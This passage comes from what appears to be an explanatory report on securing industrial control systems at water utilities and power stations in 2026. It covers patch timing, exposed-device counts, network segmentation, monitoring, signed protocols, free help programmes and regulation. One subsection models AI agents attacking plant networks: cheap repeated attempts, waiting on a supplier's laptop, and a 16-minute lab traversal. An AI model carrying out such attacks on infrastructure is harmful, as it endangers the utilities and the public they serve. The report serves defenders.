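Nozomi Networks (2026) says the directive covers OT wherever it forms part of an agency's information system, and that agencies must apply it in full by 7 December 2026. One provision suits plants well because taking a device off the internet can lengthen its deadline. An agency that cannot patch a building controller within three days, for example, can disconnect it to gain time. Starks reports that the industry coalition wants a further directive devoted to OT. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in September that most civilian agencies had not met 2023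 requirements for connected devices, so prompt compliance with BOD 26-04 seems unlikely.

The directive does not bind private owners or local utilities. CISA "strongly encouraged" them to follow it, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology. WaterISAC passed it on to water utilities for information in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape*.

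European law sets fewer specific deadlines. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, which covers energy, drinking water, transport and some manufacturing, requires operators to handle vulnerabilities as part of managing risk but sets no deadline for patching. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, as adopted, requires manufacturers from 11 September 2026 to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products, including products already on sale. This addresses the delay that Dragos complained about, though notifying the authorities does not itself warn the public.

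### A year at a plant with one shutdown

Suppose the power station has just restarted when the maker publishes its notice and a patch on 15 June 2026. The next shutdown begins 334 days later, on 15 May 2027. The table compares the station's dates with the measured pace of attackers. The dates are invented, except for the two CIP-007 limits. The percentages are shares of the flaws in VulnCheck's sample, all of which attackers eventually used.

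| Day | Date | At the station | Among attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 June | The notice and the patch come out | Attacks have begun on 23% of the flaws |
| 5 | 20 June | Staff have found the affected PLCs and blocked outside access to them at the firewall | |
| 24 | 9 July | | Median date for a public exploit (Dragos) |
| 31 | 16 July | | Attacks have begun on 39% |
| 35 | 20 July | Last day to check whether the patch applies | |
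| 70 | 24 August | Last day to install it or write a plan | |
| 80 | 3 September | | Attacks have begun on half |
| 100 | 23 September | Testing on the spare PLC ends | |
| 334 | 15 May 2027 | The patch goes in | Attacks have begun on nearly 70% |

The firewall block is in place 329 days before the patch. The firewall is an ordinary network device, and changing it doesn't interrupt the pumps, so the station can add the block in days if it knows which PLCs it has and what traffic they need. The block is useful even when attacks began before the notice, as long as they haven't yet reached this station.

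A plant with one shutdown a year can take more than a year to patch if the notice comes too late to finish testing before the next shutdown. If the notice had come on 1 April, the station would have had 44 days before the May shutdown. With 100 days of testing, it would have missed that shutdown and waited until the following May, 409 days after the notice.

If 50 flaws a year affect the station's equipment and the notices arrive evenly, VulnCheck's distribution implies that attacks on 56 per cent of the exploited flaws would begin before the next shutdown. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4 per cent, that gives 50 × 0.014 × 0.56, or about 0.4 such flaws a year. At Dragos's rate of 4 per cent, it gives about 1.1. The station would therefore go into summer with a flaw under active attack between once every two or three years and about once a year. These would be attacks anywhere in the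 world, and few would be aimed at power stations. The estimate is also biased by its sources, because a third of the flaws in VulnCheck's sample were in software for managing websites.

The station can wait for a planned shutdown to patch nearly all its flaws, but it needs a procedure for the exceptional one. If it can block attacks on that flaw, it does so. If not, it has to weigh the risk of waiting against the cost of stopping early. Power stations also break down between planned shutdowns, and staff can install a patch they have already tested while the station is stopped for a failed bearing. That alone makes prompt testing in September worth the effort, even with the shutdown eight months off.

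### What is realistic for each kind of equipment

Internet-facing gateways, such as firewalls and the remote-access systems that engineers log in to, need patches within days. CISA's three-day deadline is a sensible target even for owners it doesn't bind. Gateways run standard software, the industrial process can continue without them for an hour, and attackers look there first. Dragos reports that the group that passes its access to control-system specialists gets in by exploiting new gateway flaws before most owners have patched them. A small utility may have only one gateway, so its operators will have to do without remote readings during the update.

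Patching quickly isn't enough even here. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes an intrusion at a US utility in May 2025. The intruders used two flaws in a device-management product to copy staff details and login tokens, which they then used to move through the utility's network. A patch installed the next day would have fixed the flaws but left the stolen logins working. Investigators could not tell whether the intruders had gone on towards the control systems, because nobody had recorded traffic in the neighbouring networks. Dragos says stolen remote-access credentials figured in 73 per cent of all the incidents it has handled. An owner who patches a gateway late should assume somebody got in first, look for signs of intrusion and change the passwords.

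Engineering workstations can be patched within weeks. The PLC keeps running its program while the workstation is off, so owners don't need to wait for a shutdown, and a plant with two workstations can update one and keep the other as a fallback. The delay comes from the vendor, which has to confirm that its programming software still works after a Windows update. A few weeks is about as long as an owner should accept, because the median exploit becomes public after 24 days and one group Dragos tracks targets these workstations with published code. Help Net Security also notes that companies often treat them as ordinary office machines. As a result, they get updates, sometimes before the vendor's software is ready, but companies can overlook how much an intruder could do from one.

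PLCs in a continuous process can realistically be patched only at the next planned shutdown, and owners should use the wait to block traffic that could exploit the flaw and to test the patch. Where the process allows short stops, as at the hilltop tank, a few weeks is enough. Patching matters most on newer controllers that check who is sending commands, because the flaw may let an attacker bypass that check.

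Devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates will not get patches. Each new flaw stays open for as long as the device is in service and remains dangerous years after it is published. Nearly a third of the flaws that attackers began exploiting in early 2026 had been public for more than a year, and 11 per cent for more than four. The only good option for unsupported gateways is to replace them soon, since they are cheap compared with the plant and anyone can reach them. In 2026 CISA issued federal agencies a separate directive on such devices, BOD 26-02.

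Controllers are harder to replace. The owner can put a compensating control in front of the device, stock spares, and plan the replacement for a shutdown some years ahead. Knowing when the maker will end support would help with that planning. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to support most products sold in the EU from December 2027 for at least five years, and longer where buyers can expect longer use. If a maker offered only five years of support for a PLC that stayed in service for fifteen, the upper end of NIST's range, the plant would run it without updates for the last ten.

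## Separating control systems from other networks

The power station that waited 334 days for its patch had blocked access to the affected controllers at its firewall within five days. This is a simple form of segmentation, which means dividing a network so that only necessary traffic passes between the parts. Segmentation suits old equipment because it changes the network around the PLC while the PLC keeps running unchanged. It also blocks ordinary commands from unauthorized senders, which no patch does.

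The fullest recent official advice is *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's NCSC issued in January 2026 with partners in Australia, Canada, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Its eight principles are goals, not minimum requirements. The agencies regard segmentation around obsolete equipment as a stopgap until the owner replaces it, which could take a decade for a PLC with a fifteen-year working life.

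### Counting exposed devices

Scanning companies count exposed devices by contacting internet addresses in an industrial protocol and recording which ones answer as a control system would. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives about 134,000 such hosts worldwide in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), from the security ratings company Bitsight, gives about 180,000 for 2025. It counts every address that answered in any of 15 protocols at some point in a month.

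These devices are a small part of all control equipment. Even if all 180,000 used Modbus, they would be under 3 per cent of the seven million Modbus devices analysts have counted in North America and Europe. But attackers can do harm with a small fraction of them. The activity CISA saw in July 2026 targeted more than 100 exposed water systems and led to boil-water notices.

The published totals contain several errors, some of which make them too high and others too low. One is that many of the devices counted are honeypots, decoys that imitate a controller so that researchers can watch who attacks it. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) found about 150,000 addresses responding in 17 industrial protocols and looked for signs of imitation, such as a host that seemed to run both a factory controller and a Bitcoin service. They classed 15 per cent as decoys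 in April 2024 and 25 per cent in January 2025. For some protocols the share reached 92 per cent. They were reasonably confident about two-thirds of the decoys and less sure of the rest.

Counting hosts also exaggerates the number of sites. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026), a researcher at the security company Flare, examined 434 American hosts whose responses identified them as Rockwell equipment. Many had neighbouring addresses and looked alike from outside, as devices at one site would, and grouping them left 285 probable installations. Cheek also found that more than a third of the Rockwell hosts Censys had counted worldwide were cellular modems with a controller behind them.

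Other errors make the totals too low. Many devices are online only some of the time because their links fail and recover. A count at one moment found 1,512 Rockwell hosts in the United States after Cheek removed the decoys, while a month-long count found 2,810. Umbelino warns that devices often change address, which would make the same device appear twice in a long count. Cheek tracked serial numbers for the Rockwell equipment and found that only 28 of 2,623 devices had changed address. Scans can also miss the oldest equipment. A separate search for early Rockwell controllers, which use a different protocol, found 41 in the United States, 34 of which the main count had missed.

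If the corrections for decoys and shared sites applied everywhere, the 134,000 hosts would represent about 66,000 sites (134,000 × 0.75 ÷ 1.52). Allowing for devices that come and go would raise that to roughly 120,000 over a month. The errors may therefore nearly cancel, but the estimate is rough because two of the three corrections come from one maker's equipment in one country.

The trend matters more for judging whether warnings work. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) counted 5,219 Rockwell hosts on 7 April 2026, the day of the first federal warning about Iranian attacks. By 30 July the number had fallen to 4,148, according to Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026). In the United States it fell by about a quarter, from 3,891 to 2,945. Some owners probably disconnected their controllers, but Cheek points out that two snapshots cannot show whether a controller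 was disconnected or its link happened to be down. In the earlier worked example, a cut of a quarter would lower the 1.6 harmful events a year to about 1.2, compared with 0.16 after the tenfold cut.

Europe's share of the world's exposed hosts fell from 36.5 to 32 per cent between 2024 and early 2026, or from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000. France, Italy and Belgium account for most of the drop. Censys mentions the EU's NIS2 directive as a possible reason but has no evidence that it was the cause. Europe still has large clusters of exposed equipment. Of the 4,117 Siemens S7-1200 hosts that Censys found in July, 86 per cent were in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria, mostly on mobile carriers' networks.

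### Links that nobody recorded

About 70 per cent of the hosts in the Censys total are on consumer and mobile networks. An attacker can lock a PLC there without knowing who owns it, but a researcher who finds one exposed can usually learn only which carrier owns the address. The carrier has no authority over the PLC and may not know what it is, so the researcher's warning may never reach the utility.

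Utilities use cellular modems because a remote pump house may have no other connection, and because a modem lets a contractor check a fault without a two-hour drive. But ten years after the contractor installs the modem, its engineer can have changed jobs and nobody at the utility may know the modem exists. In August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that owners who rely on integrators, the firms that design and install control systems, may not realise that their equipment is exposed. The agencies told owners to pass the warning on to their integrators and ask them to make the changes. The July update of the spring warning by NSA, CISA and others lists integrators first among its intended readers.

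Integrators tend to install the same design everywhere. Umbelino argues that if a device is badly configured at one facility, the same mistake probably exists at every site that integrator has set up. This may have helped the July attackers, but it could also help defenders, because one integrator that corrects its standard design and revisits its customers might protect dozens of towns.

An owner can search from outside for internet connections to its control systems. Paganini reports that CISA published guidance on this on 21 August, and the NCSC recommends checking all of the organisation's public addresses, including those that suppliers use on its behalf. But a utility can hardly scan a modem that it doesn't know about and whose address belongs to a carrier, so someone also has to open the cabinets and look. Cheek advises asking every contractor what it has installed, inspecting the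 modem as well as the PLC, and repeating the check on different days because the link may be down on the first.

Radio links are also easy to miss. The NCSC notes that a network diagram may omit an unsecured radio link inside a plant, even though the link is part of the network's outer edge. Vitek Boden used such a link in Maroochy.

### What each measure blocks and costs

| Measure | What it blocks | What stays open | Main cost |
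|---|---|---|---|
| Taking devices off the internet | Strangers anywhere in the world | Intruders in the office network | Site visits, or a private link |
| Buffer zone between office and plant | Direct connections from office computers to controllers | Misuse of the servers in the zone | Extra servers that need patching |
| Firewalls limited to named connections | All traffic that is not on the list | Bad commands from a machine on the list | A full record of legitimate traffic |
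| One-way gateway | All incoming traffic on that link | Other links, laptops and memory sticks | Special hardware; no remote control over the link |
| Controlled remote access with a second login factor | Use of a stolen password alone | An approved user's infected computer | Slower access; one more system to maintain |
| Write protection on the PLC | Remote changes to its program | Changes to values that operators need to adjust | A trip to the cabinet for each program change |

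Disconnecting control systems from the public internet gives the most protection for the least money. It would have prevented the July lockouts, the defacement at Aliquippa and the opening of the valve at Risevatnet. CISA lists this step first in its advice to water utilities and says remote access should go through a gateway or a virtual private network, an encrypted link that users have to log in to. Carriers also offer private cellular connections that outside scanners cannot reach, so remote sites such as water tanks can keep their modems.

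The NCSC recommends keeping a copy of the plant's data on a server in a buffer zone, a separate network between the office and the control system. Managers can then see tank levels and pumping costs without their computers querying the control system. The plant sends its readings to the server, and office computers read only that copy. All connections start from inside the plant, so its boundary needs no opening for incoming traffic. In Monterrey, the industrial gateway was reachable from the office network, and only its login page kept the intruder out.

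Buffer zones also help with patching, because the machines at the boundary are ordinary computers and firewalls that staff can update or replace without stopping a pump. For this reason, the NCSC wants owners to spend money on these machines and never use obsolete devices at the boundary.

Firewalls between parts of the plant should block all connections except those on an explicit list. The simplest firewalls check only which machine is connecting to which, and the NCSC considers this the minimum between zones in any plant. More expensive firewalls inspect the message itself. For the tank, such a firewall could let an office server read the water level over Modbus but block it from changing a set point. Micro-segmentation, the finest division, applies such rules to individual devices, so that a sensor can communicate only with its own controller.

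It is hard to list every connection the firewall must allow. A plant that has grown for thirty years has connections that nobody remembers, and some matter only once a year, during a shutdown or an emergency. If the list omits one, the process can stop when somebody needs that connection. This is the main reason why dividing up an existing plant's network takes months, although the firewall can be installed within a day.

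A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware that can carry data in only one direction. A configuration error can open a firewall to inbound traffic but cannot reverse a diode. Diodes suit a power station that sends readings to a market operator and needs no instructions back. The NCSC warns against the common workaround of installing two diodes in opposite directions and joining them with software, because this lets outside data reach the plant again. Laptops and memory sticks also bypass a diode, and contractors carried Stuxnet between networks on such devices.

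Remote access needs the most care because it is a deliberate opening into the control network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, calls remote access a major weakness in OT. "Zero trust" is the practice of checking every request as if an intruder were already inside. The agencies strongly recommend a jump host, a single well-protected computer in the buffer zone that every remote user has to pass through. Because an old PLC does not check who connects to it, the jump host does so by requiring a password and a second factor, such as a code from a physical key. The jump host can also record the session and limit it to an agreed time.

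Write protection is the cheapest measure after disconnection, and on some controllers it is free. Many PLCs have a switch or key that decides whether they accept a new program over the network. EPA's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026) lists keeping PLCs in run mode, which blocks remote changes to the program, as one of three immediate steps. The Triton attackers could rewrite a safety controller partly because staff had left its key in the wrong position. Even with write protection on, an intruder can still change a tank's set point, because the PLC must accept that change from operators in the control room.

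### Where real networks fall short

Many plants have control systems that look separate from other networks on a diagram but are connected in practice. CISA and its partners write that segmentation alone is "not foolproof", since people connect networks meant to stay separate, misconfigure virtual networks and allow too much traffic through. They advise owners not to buy equipment that depends on isolation for its safety.

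Flat networks, which have no internal divisions, are the worst case. Lviv's heating company had one, and attackers who got in through a flaw in a router reached the controllers directly. The NCSC describes a common version in which a supplier connects remotely to maintain one machine and can reach every other device in the plant. A flat network also means that in an emergency staff can only cut off the whole site.

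Shared logins can undo the separation between office and plant networks. Some companies use one central directory of user accounts for both, so an intruder who steals an administrator's login in the office can get through the firewall as a legitimate user. CISA and its partners cite the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, which has copied such directories from American infrastructure companies, and recommend a completely separate directory for OT that has no trust relationship with the office directory. Oldsmar's water plant, where all the computers shared one remote-access password, had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

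Exposed controllers usually have other services exposed alongside them. Among the Rockwell hosts that Cheek examined, 884 also exposed remote screen control to the internet, 534 a database and 522 shared files. Disconnecting only the PLC at such a site would still leave attackers a way in.

Even careful designers make mistakes, such as the router error in AISI's Zero Energy range. A utility should assume its own rules contain errors and test them from the outside, preferably after every change.

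### What separation does against an AI agent

An agent can retry a failed attack at very little cost. Suppose each attempt to cross from the office network to the plant network has a 5 per cent chance of success, an invented figure. At $168 an attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 50 attempts would cost $8,400. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A barrier that would wear out a human team might stop an agent for only a few days.

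Removing the path altogether would reduce the chance of success by that route to zero, however many attempts the attacker made. If the path stayed but staff detected one failed attempt in five and then shut the intruder out for good, the chance of success would be about 21 per cent at most, even with unlimited attempts (0.05 ÷ 0.24). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that fails once may fail the same way again, so the 92 per cent figure is too high. Separation and detection still work best together, because detection limits how often an agent can try.

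Separation cannot stop an attacker from misusing a connection that has to stay open. The operator's workstation must be able to command the PLC, so anyone who controls the workstation can command it too. In the 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, the attackers entered through the companies' own remote connections and opened breakers from the operators' screens. Even a perfect list of permitted connections would have allowed those commands. An agent that takes over an engineer's computer can misuse its connections in the same way, and can also read the engineer's files.

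Time limits on access help less against an agent than against a person. A supplier's connection that is open for four hours a month is closed more than 99 per cent of the time, so an opportunist will probably find it shut. But an agent on the supplier's laptop can wait for three weeks and start work the minute the connection opens. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, one agent took just over 16 minutes to get from the network's edge to the control network.

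### Monitoring inside the control network

Dragos, which sells monitoring products, and the NCSC, which does not, both want owners to monitor their control networks as well as protect them. The NCSC calls monitoring the last line of defence.

Unusual activity is easier to spot on a control network than on an office network because SCADA software polls the same PLCs for the same readings every few seconds, year after year. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA suggest looking for commands from a computer that is not an engineering workstation, program changes without a matching work order, and activity at odd hours or at a pace no person would keep. An agent exploring an unfamiliar plant would probably produce some of these signs, at least at first.

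Monitoring on a control network usually has to be passive. Sensors copy traffic but send nothing, because the active scans that IT staff routinely run can knock an old controller offline. Owners pay for sensors on each part of the network they monitor, and CISA advises those with small budgets to start with the largest or most important parts.

Monitoring is weakest against intruders who behave like staff. CISA and its partners note that network monitors inside the plant typically do not detect misuse of remote access until the intruder starts sending harmful commands. That is too late if the command opens a breaker. Software on the workstations could detect the misuse sooner, but it needs long compatibility tests and may affect the manufacturer's warranty. The NCSC adds that some owners switch off alerts during maintenance to avoid false alarms, and an attacker who knows the schedule can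 hide their activity during those periods.

Dragos estimates that fewer than one in ten OT networks have it. The company has a commercial interest in that estimate, but investigators of the May 2025 intrusion at an American utility encountered the same gap.

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it, so the NCSC wants every owner to have a tested plan for isolating the plant from other networks. If the plant's network is well divided, staff can cut one supplier's access without disconnecting anything else. If readings leave through a one-way gateway, that link can stay up while every other connection is down. The plan should also cover contracts, because a supplier that normally works remotely will have to send somebody to the site. Monitoring gives a utility little protection against a 16-minute attack if its alerts go to an inbox that one person reads on weekday mornings. Such a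 utility would do better to spend the money on removing network paths into the plant.

### Protocols that check the sender

Authenticated versions of the old protocols would remove the original weakness. The sender attaches a signature computed from the message's contents and a secret key, and the receiving device rejects any message whose signature does not match. An intruder without the key could still send an order over the tank's network to raise the set point, but the PLC would reject it.

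DNP3 Secure Authentication adds authentication to DNP3, the protocol that American water and electricity utilities use. Modbus/TCP Security puts Modbus messages inside TLS, the encryption that protects web pages. CIP Security protects the protocol family that Rockwell uses. OPC UA is a newer standard with signing and encryption built in. The NCSC wants owners to use these secure protocols by default and to write a business case for every exception.

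Umbelino describes adoption of security features as remarkably low for almost every protocol he tracks. Most utilities that use DNP3 still run it without authentication, and CIP Security needs hardware that is not yet standard. Newer protocols can also run unsecured, and Umbelino's scans in 2025 found many OPC UA servers with security set to "None".

CISA asked operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food what keeps them from securing communication in their control systems. It worked with equipment makers and standards bodies and published the answers on 10 February 2026 as *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security reports that cost came up first. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as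 much as the component did, and some makers also charge for a licence.

Keys and certificates were the next obstacle, and most operators said they needed outside help to manage them. A certificate is a digital document that ties a key to a device, and it expires. At many sites the operators look after the devices, the security team looks after the certificates, and nobody is fully responsible for renewing them. Operators feared that a certificate would expire unnoticed and a device would then reject a critical safety message. Some were considering starting without enforcing expiry dates, which would reduce security but make them willing to turn the system on.

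Speed limits the use of signed messages in a few places. One standard for substations allows 3 milliseconds for certain messages that tell protective relays to act, and an old processor may not be able to check a signature in that time. Slow processes, such as filling a tank over an hour, don't have this problem. Signing proves who sent a message and leaves it readable by monitoring tools. Many operators wrongly thought that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would have stopped those tools from reading the messages.

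Owners who cannot replace a device can put a gateway in front of it that signs traffic on its behalf. The link between them stays unprotected, but it may be only two metres of cable inside a locked cabinet. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure thinks many sites cannot safely add cryptography to their existing equipment. In Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), he concludes that sites will get secure communication mainly by buying new equipment, and will rely on monitoring and other controls until then.

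The operators CISA interviewed often preferred to spend on segmentation and monitoring, whose costs they could predict. Putting these before message signing is reasonable for most of them. Signing stops a rogue device on the control network, but an agent that has taken over the engineering workstation can use the workstation's own key. A utility with an exposed modem and a shared password gains far more from fixing those problems than from signing.

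### An order of work

The NCSC suggests ranking systems by how much depends on them, whether a fail-safe exists, how long a change would take and who is currently attacking. It warns that the cheapest step may not help the most. For a small water utility in 2026, though, the cheap steps are also the urgent ones.

| When | Small water utility | Large grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Take PLCs off the public internet; set them to run mode; replace default passwords; save a clean copy of each program | Search its own and its suppliers' addresses for exposed devices; close unused remote accounts; check that emergency accounts raise an alarm |
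| Months | Get a list of links from every contractor; set up one remote-access route with a second login factor; put a firewall between office and plant | Separate office and plant logins; limit suppliers to agreed times; monitor control centres and main substations; rehearse isolation |
| Years | Replace unsupported controllers; require signed protocols in new ones | Divide substations more finely; use one-way links for outgoing data; introduce signed protocols |

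A small utility should call its contractor before unplugging anything. If the well pump gets the tank level through the modem, unplugging the modem means someone has to watch the level until a private link is in place. Staff can manage this for a few days if they know how to run the pump by hand. The saved programs should come from a copy the utility trusts, because the attackers in the spring altered programs and left them running. Two or three people can do all this in a week at a handful of sites, but forty stations will take longer.

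In the following months, a utility's arrangements with its contractor matter as much as its equipment. A utility with three employees will not run its own buffer zone, but it can require all remote work to go through one route that it can switch off. Monitoring can wait unless a neighbouring utility or the contractor can watch the alerts. The utility can replace each controller at the end of its life, when buying one that checks who is sending it commands adds the least cost.

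A large grid operator has usually taken its controllers off the internet already, and the law requires some of its network separation. Its weak points are more likely to be suppliers, shared logins and the hundreds of permitted connections that have built up since. Separating the office and control room login directories is tedious and affects every employee, but it prevents an attacker from using a stolen office password to reach the control room. Monitoring also becomes useful sooner because the operator has staff to watch alerts at night.

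Help Net Security reports that CISA advises operators to introduce the signed protocols first for remote access and for loading new device software, where a forged message could do the most damage. The relay messages with the 3-millisecond limit will probably come last. Until then, operators can keep the relays on a separate network with no route from the office network.

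## Money, rules and limits on the models

A few people could do the most urgent work at a small water utility in a week. Whether they do depends on whether the utility can spare them and whether anyone requires the work. Free help has grown since the attacks of July 2026, but the largest programme with a published target would reach only about 1% of American utilities. No federal rule tells a water utility to disconnect an exposed controller. AI companies can restrict their own models, which gives owners more time to secure their plants but doesn't remove any of the ways attackers can get in.

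### Staff and budgets

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, which supply the same people year-round, and 91 per cent of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to MSW Magazine's *Water Watch Center launches to defend rural utilities from cyberattacks* (2026). Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural systems are severely short of money and usually employ no security specialist. In a 2024 survey by the engineering consultancy Black & Veatch, 47 per cent of respondents named staffing as the main obstacle to securing control systems, and 37 per cent named money.

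The American Water Works Association, the water industry's main professional body, reported in *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025) that two-thirds of utility executives ranked cybersecurity and privacy as a top priority, while a quarter of small systems had limited ability to address it. In a 2026 industry survey covered by Smart Cities Dive, nearly three-quarters ranked it as a priority, and nearly a quarter of small systems still had little or no ability to act. The questions may have differed, but concern seems to have grown faster than the ability to act.

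Security also competes with a utility's other expenses. AWWA estimates that the critical needs of drinking water utilities will cost $2.1 to $2.4 trillion over 25 years, or roughly $84 to $96 billion a year. The Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force's *Securing the Future of Water* (2025) acknowledges that other priorities, such as regulatory requirements, can legitimately come first. A manager who has a legal deadline for water quality but none for securing a forgotten modem will put water quality first. Federal money does not always go to the weakest systems. One set of EPA grants, worth $11.75 million and covering extreme weather as well as cyberattacks, went to ten projects at midsize and large systems.

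Free help alone does not solve the staffing problem. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit organisation, offered water utilities a free course with a personal coach and hoped to enrol up to 200 over two years. Its *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that 113 utilities expressed interest, 72 started and 43 finished. The course should have taken about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. In a survey of 57 participants, 26 said a lack of security staff might keep them from acting on what they had learned, and 24 mentioned money. Some participants were their utility's only employee.

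The institute phoned more than 1,000 utilities, but only a handful of those calls led a utility to start the programme. Over half of the utilities that came through a water association they already knew finished, compared with a third of the others. These numbers are small and come from volunteers, who were presumably keener than most, so a programme for reluctant utilities would probably get worse results.

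### The help launched in 2026

| Programme | What it provides | Who receives it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center, August | Monitoring by outside security firms; advice | Utilities serving under 10,000 people | More than 100 systems in contact; help under way in 26 states |
| Project Watershed 250, 31 August | Assessments and hands-on repairs | Water utilities in Texas; no target published | No figures published |
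| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, 8 October | AI models, engineers and threat research | 11 security firms, consultancies and equipment makers, for use with their customers | Several partners using Claude to fix flaws; no count |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, 20 October | Monitoring software, hardware, installation and training | Up to 500 water, power and gas utilities | No figures published |

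The Water Watch Center, a joint project of the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer group from the hacker conference DEF CON, pays five security firms to watch small utilities' networks and respond to intrusions. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems had contacted the centre by November. That is a good start for three months' work, but it is only about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 45,000 small systems, and contact is only the first step. The centre relies on philanthropic grants, and its founder thinks the federal government will eventually have to step in, according to *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026).

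The White House's own effort, Project Watershed 250, is a six-month pilot in Texas. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 companies providing services, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, with EPA and CISA as federal partners. *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (Coker, 2026) reports that utilities pay nothing. In *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), Texas Cyber Command promises assessments and hands-on repairs, the kind of help the Cyber Readiness Institute found lacking.

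Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and the announcement did not specify how many would take part, according to MeriTalk. If each company helped ten utilities, the pilot would reach 130, or under 2 per cent. It would be more useful as a trial of what works, since the White House plans to extend it to other sectors (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors*). For that purpose, the organisers would need to publish how many controllers came off the internet and how many repairs utilities completed, not just the number of assessments.

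Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute started their foundation with about $10 million in money and their own services, the latter presumably at their own valuation. It is open to utilities with annual revenue under $100 million, a group of more than 50,000 organisations (Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute, 2026). The first phase covers 500 utilities, at most 1 per cent of the group, at about $20,000 each. At 500 a year, the foundation would need at least a century to reach them all.

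Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that participants can stay in the programme without a time limit and that no government is involved. Accenture will install the software, which helps utilities that have nobody to do it. But the main product is Dragos's monitoring platform, which is rarely what a small utility needs first. The foundation would do the most good if the technicians who install the software also shut exposed connections. Dragos takes part in three of the four programmes in the table. Some utilities that start with free software may later become customers, though more than 100 were already using it free of charge before the foundation existed.

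Anthropic's programme works through partners, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Booz Allen and two makers of industrial equipment, Rockwell Automation and Hitachi. They get Anthropic's strongest models, on-site engineers and its research on attackers, and use them to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn which methods are practical. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that the company has not explained who pays for the computing or how partners will test a fix without disrupting a utility.

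A separate Anthropic program offers state, local and tribal governments up to $15 million in Claude credits, with up to $100,000 for a smaller government, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. The credits would buy a lot of analysis but would not pay for staff to visit sites such as pumping stations.

### Who has to act

The North American grid has binding security standards. After the 2003 blackout, Congress gave the energy regulator FERC the power to approve and enforce reliability rules, which NERC writes. Besides setting patch deadlines, the security rules, called the CIP standards, require owners to classify their systems by how much harm losing them would do, control who can log in, put a guarded boundary around the more important control networks, train staff and report incidents. Auditors check compliance, and fines for one violation can exceed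 a million dollars a day.

These standards cover the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations. State regulators oversee most local distribution, although distribution companies were the ones that lost control of their breakers in Ukraine in 2015. It is hard to tell whether the standards work, because the owners they cover also have the most money and staff. The spring 2026 campaign reached controllers at some American energy organisations, but the agencies did not disclose whether any of them came under NERC's rules.

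The water sector has nothing comparable. A 2018 law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, write an emergency plan and certify to EPA every five years that they have done so. The law sets no minimum level of protection, and a town the size of Braham is too small to be covered. Fortune (2024) reports that EPA took nearly 100 enforcement actions over these assessments and plans between 2020 and May 2024.

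In March 2023 EPA tried to go further by telling states to check cybersecurity during the sanitary inspections they already carry out at water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and AWWA and the NRWA joined the case. A federal appeals court suspended the rule that July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

The opponents argued that EPA had skipped public consultation, that small systems' customers would bear the cost, and that inspectors who know about wells and tanks were poorly qualified to judge networks. The last objection was fair for a full security audit but weaker for the problems behind the July 2026 attacks, since an inspector can ask what the modem in the cabinet is for, or whether anyone has changed the factory password, without being a network specialist.

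The water industry is less hostile to regulation than the lawsuit suggests. AWWA now calls for nationwide minimum requirements, provided that water professionals help write them and the requirements account for a system's size. A House bill from April 2025, the Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act, would create a standards body for water modelled on NERC.

Other bills in Congress offer money or information without imposing a security standard. AWWA has asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity for Rural Water Systems Act (H.R. 2109 and S. 1018), renew a grant programme for state and local governments, and extend for ten years a 2015 law on sharing threat information. The rural water bill may be the most useful to small utilities. It would add cybersecurity to the Circuit Rider Program, whose technicians already travel between rural water systems to help with practical problems.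 Operators know these technicians, which matters a lot given the institute's experience with phone calls, and the technicians can inspect equipment in person.

The House version went to committee after it was introduced in March 2025. Greig wrote in October 2026 that federal efforts on utility security had stagnated and that states, including New York, were drafting their own rules. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

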